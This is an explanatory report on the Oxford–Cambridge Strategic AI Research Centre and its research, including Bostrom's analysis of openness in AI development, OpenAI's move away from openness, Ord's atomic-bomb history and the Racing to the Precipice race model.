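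His later profiles describe a smaller role in SAIRC. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre both credit him with co-developing it in 2015, whereas CSER's profile calls him the founding Executive Director of CSER. He probably helped to design SAIRC and then represented Cambridge in it, while Bostrom ran it from Oxford.

The joint centre grew partly out of Ó hÉigeartaigh's work at both Oxford and Cambridge. He managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology from 2011 to 2014 and, according to CSER's profile of him, led research programmes at FHI until 2015. His work at FHI overlapped with his first years at CSER, which began in 2012.

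### What did Cambridge contribute?

How much of the money reached Cambridge is unknown. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed the full $1.5 million under Bostrom and Oxford. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *1 million grant for research into long term impact* says that CSER and FHI would "together receive" £1 million, without dividing the sum. The proposal summary FLI posted has no budget. FLI's 2016 report gives total spending of $2.6 million, most of it for the 37 research teams, but doesn't break it down by team. Oxford may have paid part of the grant to Cambridge, since FLI allowed subawards for centres, but none of these documents records such a payment.

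In October 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) advertised four postdoctoral posts, but all were for a different project, on managing extreme technological risk. In December Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER would hire a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy in spring 2016. That post would have been the Cambridge counterpart to Brundage's at Oxford.

That appointment had not happened by the summer. In its update for summer 2016, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2016) said only that it might recruit someone to work on AI strategy and policy or on AI milestones, if it could find a suitable candidate. It also said its existing grant money was committed. Of the nine team members listed in the update, only Yang Liu, who studied decision theory for advanced AI, had a research topic explicitly about AI. CSER did not connect Liu's post to SAIRC.

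The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence later offered a job much like the one Ó hÉigeartaigh had described. *Cambridge Postdoc Job* (2017), a February message in an online discussion group, advertised a three-year post in Cambridge on policy, responsible innovation and the future of AI. Columbia's *Job Opportunity*, a copy of the same vacancy, lists the Leverhulme Trust as the centre's funder. It is unclear whether this post replaced the one CSER had planned, or whether CSER hired its own AI policy researcher after summer 2016.

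CSER's research plans also suggest a slow start. Its 2016 update, a year after the award, lists AI strategy and policy among additional priorities for the coming year, not among its current ones. CSER planned to do this work "in collaboration with the Strategic AI Research Centre", wording that makes SAIRC sound like an outside partner, although CSER half owned the programme.

The difference in size between the two institutes explains much of the imbalance. CSER had one researcher in September 2015, when FLI expected projects to start, while FHI had 11 a few months later. CSER grew to eight researchers over the following year, but Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it was "heavily ops-constrained", meaning short of administrative staff. He was helping to launch the Leverhulme Centre during the same months.

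FLI's page on the grant shows a similar pattern. It lists three publications, two workshops and eight ongoing projects, but the only item it attributes to Cambridge is setting up the Leverhulme Centre. FLI said the centre would "greatly leverage the work of SAIRC over the coming decade", which gave SAIRC a reason to welcome it, but another funder paid for the centre's research.

FLI's list understates Cambridge's part in the workshops. According to the FHI review, CSER was a partner in the four-day workshop on responsible AI development in 2016, although Kumar's page mentions only FHI. The other workshop on the list, a week on the control problem, was a joint event with MIRI, and ten MIRI members flew in from California.

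FHI and CSER worked together again in February 2017 on a workshop about malicious uses of AI, which FHI's review calls a "joint Oxford-Cambridge" SAIRC workshop. FHI says that Brundage co-chaired it, that the Leverhulme Centre was a third organiser and that more than 30 experts attended. Several CSER researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-wrote the report that followed.

The two institutes also shared events outside SAIRC. They organised an exercise to forecast developments in bioengineering in November 2016, and CSER hosted a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) that Eric Drexler of FHI helped to lead. FHI reported both events separately from its work on AI, and neither appears on FLI's list for the grant.

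## What did the centre conclude about developing AI in the open?

The first SAIRC publication that Kumar lists is *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the centre's director, Bostrom. He concluded that developers should share their safety methods and be open about their goals. He was less sure about algorithms and source code. Sharing them does good in the near term, but close to the arrival of superintelligence it could deprive a careful developer of the lead it needs to finish its safety work.

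Bostrom (2016) first issued the paper as an FHI technical report, which Kumar dates to April. According to Timelines Wiki, the journal *Global Policy* published it in February 2017. Kumar's list links it to the centre, as does the journal's author note, which gives Bostrom's post as director of SAIRC. The funding is less clear. The journal version credits the European Research Council, in a line the journal added in August 2019, and does not mention FLI. The council was already paying for FHI's UnPrEDICT programme, so Bostrom may have used both grants, or both funders may have counted the same work.

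Bostrom thanked Brundage, the centre's policy fellow, only in the journal version, so Brundage probably commented on the paper after he arrived.

### What prompted the paper

On 11 December 2015, researchers and investors launched OpenAI as a non-profit AI laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and said it would share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, the main donor behind SAIRC's grant, and the investor Sam Altman. In an interview at the time, both argued that it would be safer for many people to have AI than for one company to control it. Altman expected that many AI systems would keep the occasional bad actor in check.

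Six days later the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and "Dr. Amoral", who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only if he has better researchers, and he loses that advantage if he publishes his designs before he has finished testing them.

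Bostrom noted the "recent interest" in openness and knew of no academic work directly on the subject. He asked what would happen to the world if AI developers became somewhat more open than they already were, and did not judge OpenAI itself. He called his answers tentative.

### What developers can be open about

Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas, unless he specified otherwise. He pointed out that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others. In 2016, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published much of their research, but not all of the code behind it. A fully open laboratory could even broadcast its meetings by webcam.

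The table sets out his judgement on each kind of openness. The examples are invented.

| What a developer shares | Example | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science | A paper on a new training method | Good in the near term, but could tighten a race later |
| Source code | The program that carries out the method | The same as for science |
| Data | A collection of labelled medical scans | Similar, but privacy can be an obstacle and many data sets suit only one application |
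| Safety techniques | A reliable way to interrupt a system | Good, if it does not give away too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | An account of what the newest system can do | Mixed: it helps society prepare but may intensify a race |
| Goals and governance | Who controls the laboratory, and for what purpose | Generally good, because it can build trust between rivals |

### The short and medium term

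Bostrom split the near-term question in two: whether openness speeds up AI, and whether faster AI is desirable.

In the short term, openness speeds up the spread of existing techniques. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't limit anyone else's, so releasing it for free lets more people benefit at almost no cost. Bostrom expected this effect to be small because so much was already public.

In the longer term, openness also affects the incentive to do new research. A firm that cannot keep its ideas to itself may earn less from them and so invest less in finding them. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have described a trade-off in which a temporary monopoly raises the price of a technology today but funds the development of the next one. However, Bostrom listed several reasons why firms would still invest. Doing research helps their staff understand other people's research. Copying takes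 time, so the inventor gets a head start. A firm that gives away its software can sell advice on how to use it. Talented researchers also want to publish to build a reputation, so a laboratory that forbids publication will struggle to hire them.

These reasons conflict, and Bostrom's answer depends on who makes the decision. If a law or new custom forces every developer to be open, the effect on the pace of research is unclear. If one laboratory chooses to be more open than is commercially sensible, it probably speeds up progress, especially in basic research. But he cited an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovation crowds out a larger amount of commercial innovation.

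Bostrom expected faster AI development to do more good than harm in the near and medium term. He noted that self-driving vehicles could reduce the 1.2 million road deaths each year, and he treated job losses as a continuation of earlier automation, which had brought large gains after a painful start. This part of the paper is less developed than the rest. He set aside worries about weapons, surveillance and fragile infrastructure because favourable effects in each area seemed at least as plausible, but he gave examples of such effects without estimating their size. He acknowledged that his optimism about the medium term rested largely on extrapolating from past technology.

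### How openness could shrink a safety lead

Bostrom used two tests for the long term, the control problem and what he called the political problem of making sure that whoever holds very powerful AI uses it for the common good.

Faster progress would leave less time for safety research, which is already fairly open and so would gain less from extra openness than other AI research. But superintelligence might also arrive in time to prevent a different catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. Bostrom gave these effects little weight because he thought a little more openness would change the arrival date only modestly.

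Bostrom gave much more weight to competition. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so the leader's margin shrinks and more groups come close to the front. This matters most if some essential safety work has to wait until the rest of the system exists. His example was a control method that needs six months of extra work after the AI is fully functional.

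Suppose a leading laboratory will have a working but unsafe system in January, and its closest rival would reach the same point in October. Six months of this nine-month lead come from methods the rival has not discovered, and three from larger computers and better data. If the leader publishes its methods early enough for the rival to absorb them, its lead shrinks to three months.

| | Methods kept secret | Methods published |
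|---|---|---|
| Leader has an unsafe system | January | January |
| Rival has an unsafe system | October | April |
| Longest pause without losing the lead | 9 months | 3 months |
| Leader finishes six months of safety work | July, three months before the rival catches up | July, three months after the rival catches up |

The leader can do all the safety work and still finish first if it keeps its methods secret. Once it publishes them, it has to skip half of that work, persuade the rival to wait, or let the rival finish first. How careful the rival is then matters a great deal, because a careful rival would also need to pause for safety work.

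Openness also adds rivals. In an invented example where each rival has an independent 5 percent chance of being willing to launch without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is about 10 percent with two rivals and 40 percent with ten. This is why Bostrom worried about the number of competitors as well as the size of the lead. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to slow down.

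A developer in a tight race can't accept a much slower system for the sake of safety, just as it can't accept a delay. A safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a comfortable lead could accept that for a while and use the time to make the safe version more efficient, or to reach a global agreement that keeps unsafe versions from being launched. In a close race, it would fall behind at once. SAIRC researchers also worked on mathematical models of races that describe this pressure.

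### Monopoly, and why more competitors may not help

If many developers can build advanced AI, a single company or small group is also less likely to take all the power and benefits for itself. Musk gave this as his reason for OpenAI. Bostrom accepted the point but argued that it does not settle the political problem.

His main reason was that openness also makes a singleton less likely. A singleton could be a global democracy as well as a dictatorship, and it could solve problems that a divided world cannot. If a future technology made it cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism but very expensive to defend against one, someone in a world with many independent powers would probably release one sooner or later, by accident or on purpose. Bostrom also feared that competing owners would multiply digital workers, conscious software that does paid work, until each earned no more than its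 running costs.

He also did not accept Altman's idea that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Laboratories that use the same published code may build systems that share a flaw and fail together. Several AI systems could also balance one another without protecting people, just as competition among humans did not protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them.

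It is also unclear who gains from openness. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms favours governments and rich companies, which can buy the most machines. If the bottleneck is a last missing idea, sharing favours small groups. Bostrom illustrated this with a deliberately simple model in which building an AI takes *k* key ideas. A lone researcher has a probability *p* of finding each idea in a given period, and so a probability *p* to the power *k* of finding them all. A larger group has a higher probability *q* of finding each idea.

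For example, let *p* be 10 percent. Ten researchers working together at the same rate then have a 65 percent chance of finding a given idea. If they must find three ideas in secret, the group has a 28 percent chance of success and an individual has a 0.1 percent chance, a ratio of about 276 to 1. If all the ideas except the last have been published, the ratio falls to 6.5 to 1, and ten individuals working separately have the same chance between them of finding the last idea as the group. Openness could therefore help a "guy in a garage" capture the future, the opposite of what OpenAI's founders wanted.

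### What openness does for safety

Bostrom counted outside participation as a benefit of openness. Developers can fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outside researchers may correct that bias. They may also be more willing than a company's staff to work on safety, which benefits everyone but earns the company little. Less careful outsiders might dilute the focus of an unusually public-spirited developer, though Bostrom added that most groups will believe they are unusually public-spirited whether or not they are.

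Openness about capabilities would give governments and the public more time to prepare. It might also make a government more likely to take over a leading project, since officials could see when and where to intervene.

He also wrote that rivals have less reason to rush if they believe they will share in the gains no matter who finishes first. This benefit does not depend on publishing any code. He suggested that developers hold shares in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate.

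Whether openness is good overall depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon and its benefits widely shared. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care most about the risk of extinction or permanent failure. Bostrom judged that, from this second point of view, the political effects of a tighter race would be negative on balance, as well as the race harming safety.

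### Start open and close later?

Bostrom's worry concerns the last stage of development. Methods published decades earlier would probably have spread by then anyway, and in the worked example, publishing them long in advance would change the final lead very little. He therefore considered a policy of openness now and secrecy later, which might bring the near-term benefits without the long-term drawbacks.

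He saw two difficulties. A laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share anything, so the policy gives little protection against monopoly. And if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, starting open gives up a useful option.

OpenAI's leaders had already discussed something very similar in private. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a message that cited Alexander's post. Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's research director, replied that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right in the short and perhaps medium term because it helped with recruitment, the motive Bostrom described three months later. Musk answered "Yup". The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit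 and OpenAI's replies to it, and appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Sutskever took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, without OpenAI having a duty to share its science. Bostrom also distinguished sharing the benefits from sharing the science, and argued that a promise to share the benefits could ease a race. But competitors have to believe the promise, and the public could not tell that OpenAI regarded its openness about science as temporary.

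### Which steps depend on assumptions

Bostrom's argument is conditional at several points. It is easy to lose sight of this in a summary of it as "openness is dangerous".

In the example above, six months of the nine-month lead come from secret methods. If the whole lead came from computing power, publishing the methods would not shorten it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought something close to this was likely. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander a month before Bostrom's paper, Hibbard (2016) argued that only a few institutions would have the computing resources for the first human-level AI. On that view, releasing code would not give a superintelligence to every careless person who downloaded it. Bostrom had acknowledged the importance of hardware but still expected more groups near the front.

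A lead of a few months also matters only if the front-runner can use it to gain a lasting advantage. Alexander assumed a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to vastly superhuman ability within weeks or months, and conceded that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow. Bostrom did not need so sudden a jump, but he did assume that a developer who loses the lead may lose its influence over what follows. Hibbard expected a slow takeoff, partly because an AI would have to interact with the world to gain knowledge. A slow takeoff would make losing the lead matter less, though Hibbard's prediction was no better tested than Alexander's.

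Another assumption concerns when safety work can be done. Bostrom raised the possibility that part of it cannot start until the system is nearly finished. If researchers could do it all beforehand, the leader would not need the pause, though it might still need to accept a slower system.

Finally, secrecy helps only if the leader is careful and uses its lead to pause. Hibbard asked how anybody would know that Dr. Good was good. He considered secret projects the greater danger, especially if companies used AI to manipulate their customers, and wanted public opinion to push governments to detect and stop them. This depends on governments being able to find such projects, which he thought their heavy use of computing would make easier. Bostrom did not assume that secretive developers would behave well, but his argument for closing late no longer holds if they use their lead to finish faster.

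Other critics thought he had drawn the categories too broadly. In *Clopen AI*, an opinion piece on FLI's website, Krakovna (2016) accepted the distinction between strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and technical information, but wanted to subdivide the latter. She argued that papers and data are less dangerous than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. A laboratory might also publish the code that defines the system's objective, so that outsiders can check it, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. In the worked example, this would mean that publishing a paper shortens the leader's lead by fewer months than a full release does.

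The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cites Bostrom's paper and argues that OpenAI had made the existing danger worse by becoming a credible competitor to DeepMind, even before it helped other competitors by publishing its results.

### OpenAI's retreat and the debate over open models

OpenAI became less open over the following years. In an undated statement of its mission, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, it still promised to publish at conferences and release free software, but it expected to create "formal processes" in the long term for keeping some information private. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing both competition and safety. A year later, in its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email as evidence that its mission had never required it to open-source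 human-level AI.

Bostrom's argument only partly supports this change, although it looks like the path from open to closed that he described. He wanted the leading developer to have time for safety work. A company that keeps its methods secret but releases products as fast as before gives up the benefits of openness without using that time. OpenAI later followed a course that does fit his advice when it set up a blog for its alignment researchers, who work on the control problem. OpenAI's *Hello World* describes the blog as a place for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published".

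Meanwhile the public debate moved from papers and code to model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training. Bostrom did not list weights as a separate kind of openness, but they change his argument considerably. He expected differences in computing power and data to keep some developers ahead after they had shared their methods. A developer that releases weights also gives away what its computing power and data produced. Rivals still need machines to run or improve the model, but they do not have to train it from scratch. In the worked example, the remaining three-month lead would disappear for that model. The developer also cannot take the weights back once people have copied them, so "start open, then close" can apply only to its next model.

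The Centre for the Governance of AI, a later organisation with roots in FHI, examined the question in a 2023 report on open-sourcing highly capable models, led by Elizabeth Seger. Seger and her colleagues concluded that some models likely to appear in the near future could be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They considered misuse as well as races, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers access. This resembles Bostrom's recommendation that outsiders should be able to help with safety without receiving everything. The Centre for the Governance of AI also lists *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* among its research.

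Many AI researchers reject that caution. In an overview of the debate, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He thinks the danger of a few companies' closed systems controlling what people read and see is much greater than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones. Bostrom had treated concentrated power as a serious drawback of secrecy, so the two disagree mainly about how likely catastrophe is and how soon it could come. On either view, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models matters because it limits how long a closed developer could pause before anyone with enough machines could run a system as capable as its own.

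## What did it work out about races, the atomic bomb and policy goals?

Bostrom's advice to close late assumes that a leading developer can keep its methods secret for months and that rivals in a close race would cut their safety work. Other strategy work that FLI lists under the grant relates to both assumptions. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, wrote a history of the atomic bomb and a draft on arms races. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote a paper on what superintelligence policy should aim for.

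### The atomic bomb as a comparison

In September 2016 Kumar reported that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded by veterans of the American bomb project, had accepted Ord's history. There is no sign that the *Bulletin* published it, and the Future of Life Institute left it out of its list of publications for that year. The Centre for the Governance of AI published it in November 2022 as *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a report of more than 40 pages. Most of the text probably dates from the original draft, since Ord consulted websites for it in February and March 2016 and gave costs in 2016 dollars. He credited FHI but mentioned neither SAIRC nor FLI, so only Kumar's list ties the history to the centre.

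Ord relied mainly on published histories, especially two books by Richard Rhodes. He chose the bomb because five powers (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan) all tried to build one during the Second World War, so historians can see which obstacles stopped some of them and not others. He also advised caution in comparing the bomb with AI, because the world is not on the brink of total war, AI is not a weapon in the way a bomb is, and companies may build it instead of governments.

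The American programme was slow to mobilise. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, but for the next three years a badly run committee spent only about $15 million. When the committee received a British report in 1941 on how to make a bomb, its head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The work sped up only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. In the three years from September 1942, the government spent more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three.

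The Manhattan Project cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. This was a lot for one invention, but it equalled only nine days of American war spending. At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one American in a thousand. Ord divided the work into "insight", sudden progress by very talented people, and "grind", steady progress that money and labour can buy. Scientific work took only 8 percent of the budget, but he thought this understated its importance, because no country could quickly find more first-rate physicists.

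### Could anyone keep the secret?

Szilard kept his 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction quiet. After Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published the result, three other scientists or teams reached the same idea within about a week. In March 1939 Szilard and Edward Teller urged Enrico Fermi not to publish, and Fermi accepted the majority's view. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. A week after the team's second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a project.

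Ord used Fermi's decision to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from a paper that Bostrom co-wrote. If any one of several people can release something dangerous, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody, even when the rest think it unwise. Fermi accepted a vote as the remedy. This worked in New York because the three men were in the same room, but Joliot-Curie had not agreed to be bound by it.

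Secrecy sometimes worked. Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water instead, which left them dependent on a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Ord did not claim that Fermi's silence was decisive. Soviet scientists published the correct figures in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently did not notice.

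Secrecy could also give information away. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of well-known physicists had disappeared from the journals. One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb was possible, since governments did not want to spend a fortune on something that might never work. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. This case fits Bostrom's mixed verdict on openness about capabilities, because a demonstration informs the public and rival governments at the same time.

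Spying did far more damage than publishing in journals. The Soviet Union collected perhaps 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb by spying, and historians often estimate that this saved it one to two years. Ord calculated that key ideas leaked between about two months and two years after each breakthrough, even from wartime laboratories with strict security. He concluded that an AI developer cannot plan to build a powerful system and leave the safety work until just before that system reaches strong general intelligence, because rivals would be close behind by then.

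This threatens Bostrom's case for closing late. In the earlier example, if the rival stole the leader's methods after two months instead of discovering them after six, the nine-month lead would shrink to about five months, too short for the safety work.

However, Ord's dates suggest that stolen ideas do not remove a lead entirely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. If spying saved it one to two years, the American lead would otherwise have been five or six years, so spying shortened it by a fifth to a third. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. A rival that stole AI methods would likewise still need computers, unless it also stole the finished system.

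Ord acknowledged that the success of Soviet spying may have depended on unusual conditions, especially the many intellectuals who sympathised with communism. He guessed that spying would remain very effective, partly because a belief in open technology might lead some people to leak information in the same way.

### What the scientists could change

Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the research, told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord called this a large mistake, since some of the best thinking on nuclear policy came from scientists. He would have asked them for written advice that the politicians were free to ignore.

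Some scientists tried to influence policy anyway. In 1944 Niels Bohr convinced Roosevelt that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race, but Churchill refused. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first had a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. The petition never reached President Truman, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, dismissed many of its signers. Ord judged that the scientists had foreseen the main problems and won some notable successes, but had not obviously done good overall.

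He was more confident that individuals could change the timetable. He listed people, among them Oliphant and Groves, who may have sped up or delayed the bomb by a year or more. But he chose them knowing that they had mattered, and he admitted that little can be learned from the list about how much influence a determined person could expect to have.

At least one of Ord's examples is doubtful. He followed Rhodes in describing the demand for "unconditional" surrender as a slip of the tongue by Roosevelt in January 1943, but Churchill had proposed the phrase to his cabinet four days earlier and reported that Roosevelt liked it.

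Ord also described how the scientists handled Teller's worry, in 1942, that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it could not, but secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their work. In a similar calculation for the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion, which was three times as powerful as they had predicted. Ord therefore doubted that the risk of error in the 1942 calculation had been small enough. He recommended a "red team" to argue against going ahead and another group to repeat the analysis independently. Both could work inside a secret project, so a developer that closes late could use them too.

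### Why a race can lead rational teams into danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. FHI issued it as a technical report in October 2013, before the centre existed, so it is not a SAIRC paper, although the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016, during the grant.

In the model, each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

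Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* at 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* at 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

In one example, two teams race with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows how able either team is. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time. The table shows what happens when team A, and then team B, starts to cut corners on safety.

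| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 59.5% | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 0.24 |

A gains by cutting its safety to 0.9 while B stays at 1, because the better chance of winning outweighs the extra risk. B then has the same reason to cut. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the extra risk of a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and both teams would have been better off staying at complete safety.

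With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, the equilibrium level of safety is *μ* divided by *e* times *n*, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derived the chance of disaster for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
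|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when success depends more on ability than on haste. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' abilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks, because it can win only by rushing. If every team knows all the abilities, the strongest takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. This formalizes Bostrom's argument that openness does harm by shrinking the leader's lead.

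Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust between them and favouring kinds of research in which rushing gives little advantage. They also suggested that teams very hostile to each other keep their progress private, although they recognised that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

The history of the bomb only partly supports merging. Ord thought it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help, and British scientists corrected a basic American mistake about which neutrons a uranium bomb needs. But the British mission to Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the plutonium bomb.

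Ord also found a case in which ignorance increased the danger. In 1942 American scientists feared that Germany might already have a reactor and use its radioactive waste to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of them were doing theoretical work on a similar weapon, until further analysis suggested Germany was unlikely to try it. This fear of the unknown is absent from the model, because its teams know the odds even when they do not know each other's abilities. Ord expected news of a close rival to speed up a race and news of a distant one to slow it down, and he left open which effect is stronger on average.

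A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, raised a different objection. Precautions may not slow a team down at all, because developers might need some kinds of safety to make a system work well in the real world. If so, not every precaution should lower a team's score, and there is less pressure to skimp on safety.

The model's highest level of enmity is also extreme. If "disaster" means everyone dies, few teams would think a rival's success just as bad. With enmity at 0.5, the two teams in the first example would choose complete safety if they knew nothing about their abilities.

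Ord may have used a similar argument in his draft on arms races. According to Kumar, Ord had presented an early version by September 2016, in which he suggested that there "might be strong incentives" to avoid such races if all the players are rational. Kumar gave no title, and it is unclear whether Ord ever made the paper public. When he discussed races in his report on the bomb, he cited Armstrong and colleagues, not a paper of his own.

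The two claims may be compatible. Both teams in the worked case would gain from a binding agreement to stay safe, so rational teams have a strong incentive to seek one. But each team would then do better by secretly breaking the agreement.

### What should policy for superintelligence aim at?

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn worked on the goals of policy rather than how developers compete. They acknowledged grants from FLI and the European Research Council, so the link to FLI is clearer than for Ord's history. They circulated a first version of their paper in 2016 and revised it heavily in 2018. Oxford University Press published it in 2020 as a chapter in a collection on the ethics of AI.

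Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) first titled their paper *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. An FHI page under that title describes superintelligence as something that developers could plausibly build "in the coming decades or century". The 2018 version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calls superintelligence a speculative prospect and treats its arrival this century as an assumption.

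A desideratum is a quality that a good policy should have. Because people disagree about politics, the three authors asked how people with many different views should change their priorities as superintelligence approaches, rather than defending a single ideal. They called this a "vector field" approach. In physics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in space. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows which way someone who starts there should move.

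For instance, a socialist and a libertarian give different weight to economic equality. The method is to work out whether both should give it more weight if machines could do almost all work and their owners received almost all the income, without deciding who is right. If so, the argument is useful to both. The method fails if every ideology would have to change in its own way, because there would be no common direction to describe. The authors claimed only that some common patterns exist.

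They grouped the desiderata under four headings.

| Heading | What would be unusual | What deserves extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous possible gains, with a risk of extinction, races and upheaval | Fast progress towards safe AI, safety techniques, the means to prevent a global catastrophe, and stability |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, nobody knows who will win, and wealth may be vast | A share for everybody, modest generosity to many causes, and continuity |
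| Population | Digital minds may be easy to copy and could suffer | Preventing their mistreatment, and agreed limits on creating new ones |
| Process | Events are fast and technical, and machines may be very persuasive | Wisdom, technical understanding, quick decisions, and protection for consent |

The argument for giving everybody a share is partly that everybody bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to any catastrophe it caused, so in fairness she should also benefit if it goes well. Promising to share the gains is also in people's own interest. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would rather be sure of a decent income than gamble on a fortune, so the promise works like insurance for all sides.

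The authors used the phrase "epsilon-magnanimity" for a small but guaranteed amount of generosity (mathematicians use epsilon for a very small quantity). They calculated that 5 percent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so this would take about two centuries at that rate, but the authors expected superintelligence to speed up growth greatly. In a world that rich, the difference between giving nothing and giving a little would matter more than the difference between giving a little and giving a lot.

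Their most contentious policy goal is "conditional stabilization". If the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophe because governments and firms cannot cooperate, someone must be able to prevent it in time. This might mean setting up a singleton, watching everyone closely or suppressing dangerous scientific knowledge. The goal applies only if the danger is real, but the means must be ready beforehand.

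Digital minds would also create problems for democracy. If a digital mind could vote and copy itself, it could create as many voters as it could afford. A society would then have to deny some persons the vote, limit the creation of new ones, or let people buy influence by paying for copies.

### Criticisms of the desiderata

A reader who had spent six to eight hours on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* was unsure what the paper was for. It repeatedly described its list as incomplete, but did not estimate how much of the important ground the list covered or explain why it was worth listing desiderata so early. The reader's best guess was that the paper was connected with the policy group that Bostrom was starting, with Dafoe as its head. The online discussion also includes a doubt about enforcement, since an inspector who sees a robot putting strawberries on plates cannot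 tell how powerful the same system would be with a different goal.

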